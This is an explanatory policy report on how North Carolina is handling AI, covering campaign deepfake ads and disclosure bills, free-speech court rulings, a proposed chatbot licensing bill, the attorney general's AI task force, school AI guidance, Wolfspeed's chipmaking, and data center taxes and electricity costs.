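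In a state Senate race in Wilmington, Republican Michael Lee's campaign ran an ad with AI-generated clips of his Democratic opponent, yoga studio owner Jessica Bichler, twisted into an impossible pose. The ad told viewers that "AI was definitely used to generate these silly video clips". Lee argued that nobody would mistake the caricature for a real event. Bichler called it "incredibly creepy" that he could make her body and voice do whatever he chose. Both candidates favored disclosure, according to WHQR's *Sunday Edition*.

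The label did not address the ad's other claims. One linked Bichler to groups that would defund the police, citing a Quaker organization she said she had never heard of. When WHQR asked for evidence, Lee supplied a screenshot of a search result, and the station concluded that the claim was probably false. Such claims fall under defamation law, which has worked in this district before, though slowly. Lee sued over an ad by his 2022 opponent, who admitted that it was "not based in actual fact" and later settled.

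WHQR also suggested that a pending House bill, apparently House Bill 934, would probably cover Lee's ad. The revised text makes that unlikely, because it excludes satire and images that a reasonable person would recognize as false.

These ads were fairly typical of the year. Sheppard (2026), in *The 5 Scariest Uses of AI in N.C. Politics This Election*, judged the state's examples "mostly weird, wild, or ham-handed", although many people had worried before the election about convincing fakes of candidates. This is one journalist's assessment, and successful fakes are harder to notice, but it suggests that a law aimed only at undetectable deepfakes would have missed most of what voters saw.

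In a national survey by Catawba College and YouGov in September 2026, 85 percent of respondents favored labels on AI-made political content. The same share favored making it illegal to distribute AI content that falsely shows a candidate or election official saying or doing something. The survey doesn't measure opinion in North Carolina specifically. The results are also only a weak mandate for state legislators, since 36 percent of respondents wanted the federal government to lead on these rules and 11 percent chose state governments.

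### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection, including much false political speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

California's Assembly Bill 2839 failed that test. The law restricted materially deceptive AI content about elections, starting 120 days before a vote, and let people sue those who shared it. Satirists could post deepfakes if they labeled them. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign ad using an imitation of her voice, challenged the law, as did the satirical website the Babylon Bee.

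In August 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled for the plaintiffs in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that its law was not the least restrictive means of doing so. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague and rejected the argument that it merely punished fraud. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that he also struck down the requirement to label parodies, because the law both censored and compelled speech.

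A companion law, which put duties on online platforms, failed instead because Section 230, the federal liability shield for online services, overrode it, according to the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. California appealed, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

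The California ruling doesn't bind courts in North Carolina, but the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, has reached a similar conclusion. In *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), it found that North Carolina's old criminal ban on false, derogatory reports about candidates was probably unconstitutional. The case arose from an ad by Josh Stein's 2020 campaign for attorney general. The court was concerned that the law could punish true statements and that it singled out speech about candidates.

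On this reasoning, House Bill 1161 would be very hard to defend because it bans harmless and truthful uses of AI along with deceptive ones. House Bill 934 has a better chance because it requires deception and excludes satire. But it would still make some political speech a crime, and prosecutors would have to decide during a campaign what counts as satire.

The usual reply is that labels burden speech less than bans do. A labeled ad still reaches voters with its message intact, and campaigns already have to say who paid for many of their ads. Of the 31 states with laws on AI in political messaging, 28 require disclosure, while Minnesota, Texas and Maryland prohibit some deepfakes, WHQR reported. California has a separate law requiring political committees to label AI-made ads, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

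John Coleman, legislative counsel at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, rejects this reply. He told WHQR that a mandatory label is compelled speech, and that many of these bills would also reach ordinary people who share memes. He also worries that a court hearing a lawsuit might take a video down for the few weeks when it could influence voters. House Bill 375 creates that risk because it requires courts to grant relief before an election if the candidate is more likely than not to win the lawsuit, even though the candidate would ultimately need "clear and convincing" evidence to prove the case.

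Whether a label is a modest burden can depend on its size. In an earlier ruling in the *Kohls* case, Mendez noted that California's required notice would fill the whole screen of many videos because its text had to be as large as the largest text in the video. Senate Bill 880 had the same text-size requirement.

North Carolina's safest option would be to require a short label on paid ads that realistically depict something that never happened. That would combine the narrower trigger in Senate Bill 88 with House Bill 1072's coverage of online ads. The reform would be limited, as Colin Jackson (2026) reported in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* that the rules in Michigan and other states may not change what people see.

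### Who would need a chatbot license?

North Carolina doesn't require a license to run a chatbot. Two bills on chatbot licensing and safety, Senate Bills 624 and 963, have stayed in committee, according to Ungovr. Senator Jim Burgin, a Republican, filed Senate Bill 963 on April 30, 2026.

Senate Bill 963 would require a license from the state Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, for any chatbot that "deals substantially with health information". The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026) would require applicants to document how the chatbot works, how it handles data and how the company tests it. License holders would then have to prove that the chatbot is effective in peer-reviewed, controlled trials and compare it with human experts. They would also need insurance, a yearly outside audit and a system for reporting data breaches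 to the state within 24 hours.

An app that assesses symptoms would clearly need a license. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is a harder case, because people ask it many health questions but health isn't its main purpose. The bill doesn't define "substantially", so the department would have to settle the question in its rules.

The second part of the bill would apply to chatbots of every kind, with or without a license. It covers providers with annual revenue above $100,000, or with more than 5,000 monthly users in the United States for at least half the year. Government chatbots are exempt, as are purely educational or research services that don't make money from them. Covered companies would owe users a "duty of loyalty", meaning that they could not design chatbots or use data in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. In practice, they would have to:

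- detect and respond when a user expresses an intention to harm themselves or someone else;
- prevent emotional dependence, if the chatbot offers companionship or extended humanlike conversation;
- explain that the chatbot is not human or sentient, and get the user's consent at the start of each new interaction;
- collect only the data they need, and take reasonable care to keep sensitive personal information out of AI training.

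The attorney general or an injured user could sue for violations of these duties. The user could recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater.

The bill has serious drafting problems. Its $50,000 penalty applies to violations of the sections on chatbot identification and inspections, but not to the section that requires a license, so an unlicensed operator would be breaking the law without clearly facing that fine. The privacy rules require companies to keep some conversations for at least 60 days, yet require many of them to use messages that delete themselves after 30 days. Although the department could inspect source code and test chatbots, the only money in the bill is $50,000 for publicity.

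The trial requirement would keep untested medical advice off the market, but peer-reviewed trials can take years, and companies update their models every few months. Unless the rules said which updates needed new evidence, a license might be based on trials of a version no longer in use. Legislators could pass the duties on self-harm and emotional dependence separately, since they don't depend on licensing.

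### What existing consumer law covers

North Carolina already bars unfair or deceptive acts in commerce under G.S. 75-1.1, the main provision of its Unfair and Deceptive Trade Practices Act. According to Ungovr, the law can apply to undisclosed bots and deceptive AI practices. If a company sold counseling by "licensed therapists" but customers were talking to a chatbot, the attorney general or the customers could sue, and customers who won could recover triple damages.

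This law applies after the fact and doesn't require a company to test a chatbot, get approval for it or disclose in every case that it is artificial. It is also a poor fit for campaign deepfakes, because a political message is not usually a business transaction.

House Bill 1161 would give the attorney general a more specific role in hiring. Employers that let AI tools largely decide whom to hire or promote would need an independent bias audit within the previous 12 months. They would have to publish a summary of the audit and notify each applicant or employee at least ten business days before using the tool. A private employer could face civil penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day at first, and up to $5,000 for later violations. The bill would also let local school boards restrict students' use of AI.

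### The attorney general's task force

While these bills were pending, Attorney General Jeff Jackson, a Democrat, took a voluntary approach. In November 2025 he and Utah's Republican attorney general, Derek Brown, announced an AI task force with OpenAI, Microsoft and the Attorney General Alliance, a bipartisan organization of attorneys general. The task force aims to identify new problems with AI, develop basic safeguards that developers should follow, especially for children, and give attorneys general a standing forum to coordinate their responses.

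The task force can't make law, license a product or fine anyone, and companies can ignore its recommendations. Jackson keeps his ordinary powers, so he could still sue a company that takes part.

The main concern is that OpenAI and Microsoft sell the kind of products that Jackson may have to investigate under G.S. 75-1.1. Companies that help write the safeguards could steer them toward what they already do, and an attorney general may hesitate to sue a partner whose cooperation he needs. Jackson had been more confrontational three months earlier, when he joined 43 other attorneys general in warning AI companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, that they would be held accountable for harm to children.

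Cooperating with developers could help attorneys general learn about harmful products sooner. They usually find out from complaints, after many people have used a product, while developers know earlier what their systems can do and where the safeguards fail. A forum can also act faster than the legislature, which has left its chatbot bills in committee. The case for cooperation is stronger for sharing information than for setting standards, where the companies' interests are most likely to differ from the public's. Publishing the proposed safeguards and a list of the companies that adopted them would let outsiders judge whether the arrangement was working.

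Eight other states sued OpenAI in October 2026, but North Carolina did not. Attorneys general often wait for stronger evidence or join a case later, so this doesn't show that the task force held Jackson back. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and change its conduct, which a voluntary forum can't do.

In November 2025, Jackson also joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general who urged Congress not to block state AI laws. The following month, President Trump ordered the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but an act of Congress could override one, which is known as federal preemption. A broad enough act could stop measures like Senate Bill 963 from taking effect even if the General Assembly passed them. Whether general consumer laws such as G.S. 75-1.1 still applied to AI companies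 would depend on the act's wording.

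## How is the state handling AI in schools, research, chipmaking and data centers?

Legislators acted on AI in schools and on data center taxes in the 2026 budget, Senate Bill 257, which Governor Stein signed on July 7, 2026. The election and chatbot bills stayed in committee.

### The school guidance

The Department of Public Instruction (DPI), which oversees public schools, first issued guidance on generative AI in January 2024. It was the fourth state education department to do so, according to DPI's *NCDPI releases guidance on the use of artificial intelligence in schools* (2024). DPI revises the guidance often. The November 2024 edition, *North Carolina Generative AI Implementation Recommendations and Considerations for PK-13 Public Schools* (2024), encourages schools to adopt AI and teach every student how it works.

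The 2024 edition recommends teaching students about AI before they use it to learn. It advises against chatbots in elementary school, even ones that a teacher has set up and monitors. Middle schoolers can use teacher-supervised tools, and students aged 13 or older can start using general chatbots such as ChatGPT after training, if the school and their parents agree. Staff should train and then practice for at least four to six weeks before using AI with students.

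A sample policy on cheating has students ask the teacher whether AI is allowed, disclose how they used it and share a link to their chat. DPI warns schools that AI detectors are unreliable because they often flag honest work, especially by non-native English speakers, and miss cheating by students who know how to fool them. The department says teachers should use AI only for feedback during learning and should still read all student work themselves.

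The main privacy rule is never to enter information that could identify a student, including an ID number. DPI also suggests adding sexual deepfakes to bullying policies. A school could then discipline a student for sharing a fake nude of a classmate, even if prosecutors weren't sure which criminal statute applied.

The AI guidance for schools is advisory. The law firm Brooks Pierce's *Key Considerations for Educators Regarding AI Regulation in North Carolina* (2026) notes that the Department of Public Instruction (DPI) "strongly recommends" its roadmap, and that the state school boards association offers districts a model technology policy with an optional section on generative AI.

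DPI last updated the guidance in February 2026, according to EdNC's *As more students use AI, governor's advisory council discusses responsible integration*. DPI added a custom chatbot that helps teachers design assignments in which students use AI but still have to think for themselves. Under DPI's current literacy timeline, children from pre-K through fifth grade should not interact with AI in their learning. That appears stricter than the 2024 edition, which let elementary students suggest colors or events for stories and pictures that a teacher made with AI.

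### House Bill 301 and the budget

House Bill 301 began in March 2025 as a bill about minors' social media accounts, and the House passed it 106 to 6 that May. A Senate committee added the AI provisions in April 2026, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summaries* (2026).

The Senate's version would ban children under 14 from "addictive" social media platforms and require parental consent at 14 and 15. The definition of "addictive" depends partly on how long children spend on a platform and on features such as infinite scrolling, according to *House Bill 301*, a legislative staff analysis (Gwyn, 2026). Platforms could face civil penalties of $50,000 per violation. The rest of the bill covered AI literacy standards, school policies, tool evaluation and teacher training.

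In *NC bill blurs AI policy, social media rules*, Donna King objected that the bill combined two very different subjects. She supported the AI education provisions but argued that limits on social media raise separate questions about government and parental authority. A legislator who wanted only one half of the bill would have had to accept or reject both.

The Senate passed the bill 48 to 0 on June 10, 2026, after Republicans rejected four Democratic amendments. Senator Sydney Batch, the Democratic leader, proposed the broadest one, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026). It would have:

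- required parental consent for social media accounts through age 17;
- created a task force on AI in education;
- required labels on commercial content made with AI;
- banned companies from offering chatbot therapy to minors;
- placed a duty of loyalty on chatbot companies, much like the one in Senate Bill 963.

The amendment also had drafting problems. The label on a picture or video would have needed letters at least 30 percent as tall as the image. One heading described higher penalties for sexual AI images of minors, but the text raised penalties under the whole private-images law, which also protects adults. Senators tabled the amendment. Republicans signaled, however, that they might consider its ideas later, according to *NC ban on 'addictive' social media for children under 14* (Kingdollar, 2026).

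On June 23 the House refused to accept the Senate's changes, and a conference committee formed the next day to negotiate. Ungovr still listed the bill as a proposal in mid-July. Legislators left Raleigh on August 6 and planned to return only after the November election, according to *NC legislature adjourns until election, and Democrats fear a 'lame-duck' session* (Campbell, 2026).

The AI provisions became law anyway, because legislators put them in section 7.39 of the budget. The North Carolina General Assembly's *S257* sets out these deadlines:

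| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | DPI writes a model AI policy |
| January 15, 2027 | Every district and charter school has access to the model |
| June 30, 2027 | Each of them adopts its own policy, and online teacher training is ready |
| June 30, 2028 | Teachers complete the training, which includes 10 hours of lessons |
| 2028–2029 school year | AI literacy becomes part of the computer science standards |

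DPI's guidance remains advisory under this law. Schools must now have an AI policy, but they only have to review DPI's model before writing their own. A district could therefore allow chatbots in fourth grade against DPI's advice and still meet the deadline.

DPI must also write a framework for evaluating generative AI tools and publish two lists, one of the tools it has reviewed and one of all those in use in public schools. Parents could compare the lists to see whether their child's school uses a tool that DPI hasn't reviewed. The law requires the framework to cover privacy and security, fit with the curriculum, and accessibility. It doesn't require the framework to cover evidence that a tool improves learning, though DPI's 2024 guidance told schools to ask vendors for it.

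That omission matters because the same budget sets up programs for schools to contract for two specific products in grades 6 through 12. Khanmigo is an AI tutor from Khan Academy, and MagicSchool helps teachers plan lessons and students understand them. Schools that use Khanmigo must evaluate it before renewing a one-year contract, according to the North Carolina General Assembly, so those evaluations should produce some evidence. However, legislators chose both products before DPI had written its framework.

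The budget gives $400,000 to the Friday Institute, an education center at North Carolina State University, to develop the teacher training. One of the rejected amendments to House Bill 301 would have provided $5 million for AI education. Vera Cubero, who leads DPI's work on the guidance, said teachers need at least 10 hours of initial training and, ideally, continuing support from colleagues. The law matches that minimum, but she also said schools are losing the staff who usually lead such training.

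### Universities and research

The AI Framework for state agencies does not cover the University of North Carolina, so the UNC System and its campuses must set their own rules for research and teaching. The state still relies on universities for expertise, including for the teacher training and the evaluation of the treasurer's ChatGPT pilot. It also draws on business expertise through I-Sah Hsieh, NCDIT's deputy secretary for AI, who previously worked at SAS, an analytics software company in Cary.

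Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, works on models that people can read and check for themselves. Her research is directly relevant to the Framework's requirement that agencies explain how AI contributes to decisions. She and her colleagues developed CORELS, a method that searches for the best short list of "if-then" rules for making a prediction.

Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a commercial tool called COMPAS, whose formula is secret, to estimate whether defendants would be arrested again. In a test on records from the county, a short list of rules based on age, sex and number of prior offenses predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant could read those rules and point out a mistake in the record.

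This weakens the argument that an agency must accept a secret formula to get accurate predictions. Agencies could include a simple model among the alternatives they consider in NCDIT's impact assessment. The short list may still be unfair, since arrest records can reflect biased policing and the rules treat men and women differently. The finding also applies only to predictions from tables of data, because nobody can reduce a chatbot to a few rules.

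### Wolfspeed

North Carolina's best-known chipmaker, Wolfspeed of Durham, makes silicon carbide power devices, not the processors that run AI models. These devices control and convert electricity in electric cars, chargers and industrial equipment. Silicon carbide handles high voltages and temperatures with less wasted energy than ordinary silicon.

In 2022 Wolfspeed chose a site near Siler City, in Chatham County, for a $5 billion plant to make silicon carbide wafers, the thin discs used to make chips. State and local governments offered incentives worth hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it conditional on investment and hiring. In October 2024 the US Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement for up to $750 million in grants, but the deal was not final when the company ran short of money.

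Wolfspeed had borrowed heavily to expand, but demand from carmakers grew more slowly than the company had expected. It filed for bankruptcy on June 30, 2025, and emerged that September with about 70 percent less debt. Creditors took nearly all of its shares. The company kept the Siler City plant and later received about $700 million in federal tax refunds for its investments in manufacturing.

Wolfspeed now presents data centers as a growing market. The technical case is sound because the grid supplies high-voltage alternating current, servers run on low-voltage direct current, and each conversion wastes some energy. To supply servers with 100 megawatts, a conversion system that is 96 percent efficient draws about 104.2 megawatts. One that is 98 percent efficient draws about 102, saving more than 2 megawatts around the clock.

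The business case is weaker because Infineon, STMicroelectronics and onsemi also sell silicon carbide devices, so more data centers won't necessarily mean enough orders to fill the Siler City plant. Incentives that depend on hiring protect taxpayers better than cash paid in advance, but they can't protect a county that has planned roads, housing and water lines around jobs that come late or not at all.

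### Data center taxes

Amazon announced the state's largest data center project in June 2025, a $10 billion campus in Richmond County that would create at least 500 jobs. That is an investment of up to $20 million per job. Data centers can bring a rural county a lot of property tax revenue, but they create few permanent jobs, which has made tax breaks for them harder to defend.

North Carolina exempted large data centers from sales tax on electricity and equipment. To qualify as an "eligible internet data center", a project had to be certified by the Secretary of Commerce and meet investment requirements, according to Grant Thornton's *North Carolina and Virginia address taxation of data centers*. In April 2026, three House members proposed House Bill 1213, which would repeal the exemptions for electricity, equipment and software, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary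 for H 1213 (2025-2026)* (2026).

Stein wanted to end all the tax breaks by 2032. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, replied that this would signal that the state was "closed for business" (Skibell, 2026, *Data centers push back on North Carolina's tax plan*). Senate leader Phil Berger, a Republican, considers data centers good for the state overall but doubted that developers still needed the incentives.

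The budget repealed only the electricity exemption. EY's *North Carolina repeals sales and use tax exemption for electricity* (2026) reports that a later bill delayed the repeal by 30 days, so it applies to billing periods that begin on or after August 6, 2026. State Commerce Department estimates suggest the repeal could raise $20 million a year, according to WFAE's *NC budget framework would roll back data centers' tax exemption on electricity* (2026).

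The equipment exemption, which legislators kept, is probably worth much more than the electricity exemption to a company building an AI data center. A site that uses 100 megawatts all year consumes 876,000 megawatt-hours. At $60 each, they cost about $53 million, and a 7 percent sales tax adds about $3.7 million. The same tax on $1 billion of servers would be $70 million, and a large AI site can need several billion dollars' worth, which it must replace every few years.

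The industry's main argument is that the equipment exemption encourages companies to replace servers sooner, which gives their customers faster computing, as Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told WFAE. That may be true, but competition already pushes AI companies to buy the newest hardware. The exemption is easier to justify if it changes where they build. Democratic Representative Pricey Harrison, a sponsor of House Bill 1213, welcomed the electricity change but wanted the equipment exemption ended too, Carolina Public Press reported.

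### Who pays for the power

Duke Energy, the state's main utility, told regulators in October 2025 that it expected electricity demand in the Carolinas to grow about eight times as fast over the next 15 years as over the previous 15. Data centers are a major reason, along with new factories and a growing population. Such forecasts are uncertain because developers often consider several sites for one project, and some projects never open.

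If Duke overestimates demand and builds a power plant for data centers that don't arrive, households and other businesses may have to pay for it, because Duke recovers the cost of its plants, plus a profit, through rates that the state Utilities Commission approves. Building too little makes the power supply less reliable. Long contracts with minimum payments can shift some of the financial risk to the data centers, which owe money even if they use less power than they requested.

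A 2025 law, Senate Bill 266, shifted some fuel costs from large industrial users to households by changing how Duke Energy divides those costs among its customers. It also lets Duke start charging customers for the financing of some large plants before they are finished, and it dropped the state's 2030 target for cutting carbon emissions from power plants. Supporters argued that paying financing costs early and building the cheapest mix of plants would save customers money over time. Governor Stein vetoed the bill, but legislators overrode the veto in July 2025.

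On June 3, 2026, the House voted 69 to 44 for an energy bill that would put new restrictions on data centers. Only two Democrats supported it. The bill would also help coal-fired power plants and order a study of the state's 2050 carbon neutrality goal (Skibell, 2026, *Stringent data center bill clears North Carolina state House*). As with House Bill 301, legislators had to vote on all these subjects together.

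Local governments control zoning, so they can act on data centers without waiting for the legislature. In August 2025 the developer Tract withdrew its plan for a large data center campus in Mooresville, north of Charlotte, after residents objected. The next month Tarboro's town council refused a permit for a $6.4 billion project. Residents near proposed sites commonly worry about noise, water use and electric bills. A zoning board can reduce noise by setting limits or requiring more distance from homes, but it has no power over electric rates. Residents of a town that rejects a data center may therefore still help pay, through their electric bills, for the power plants that serve one elsewhere.
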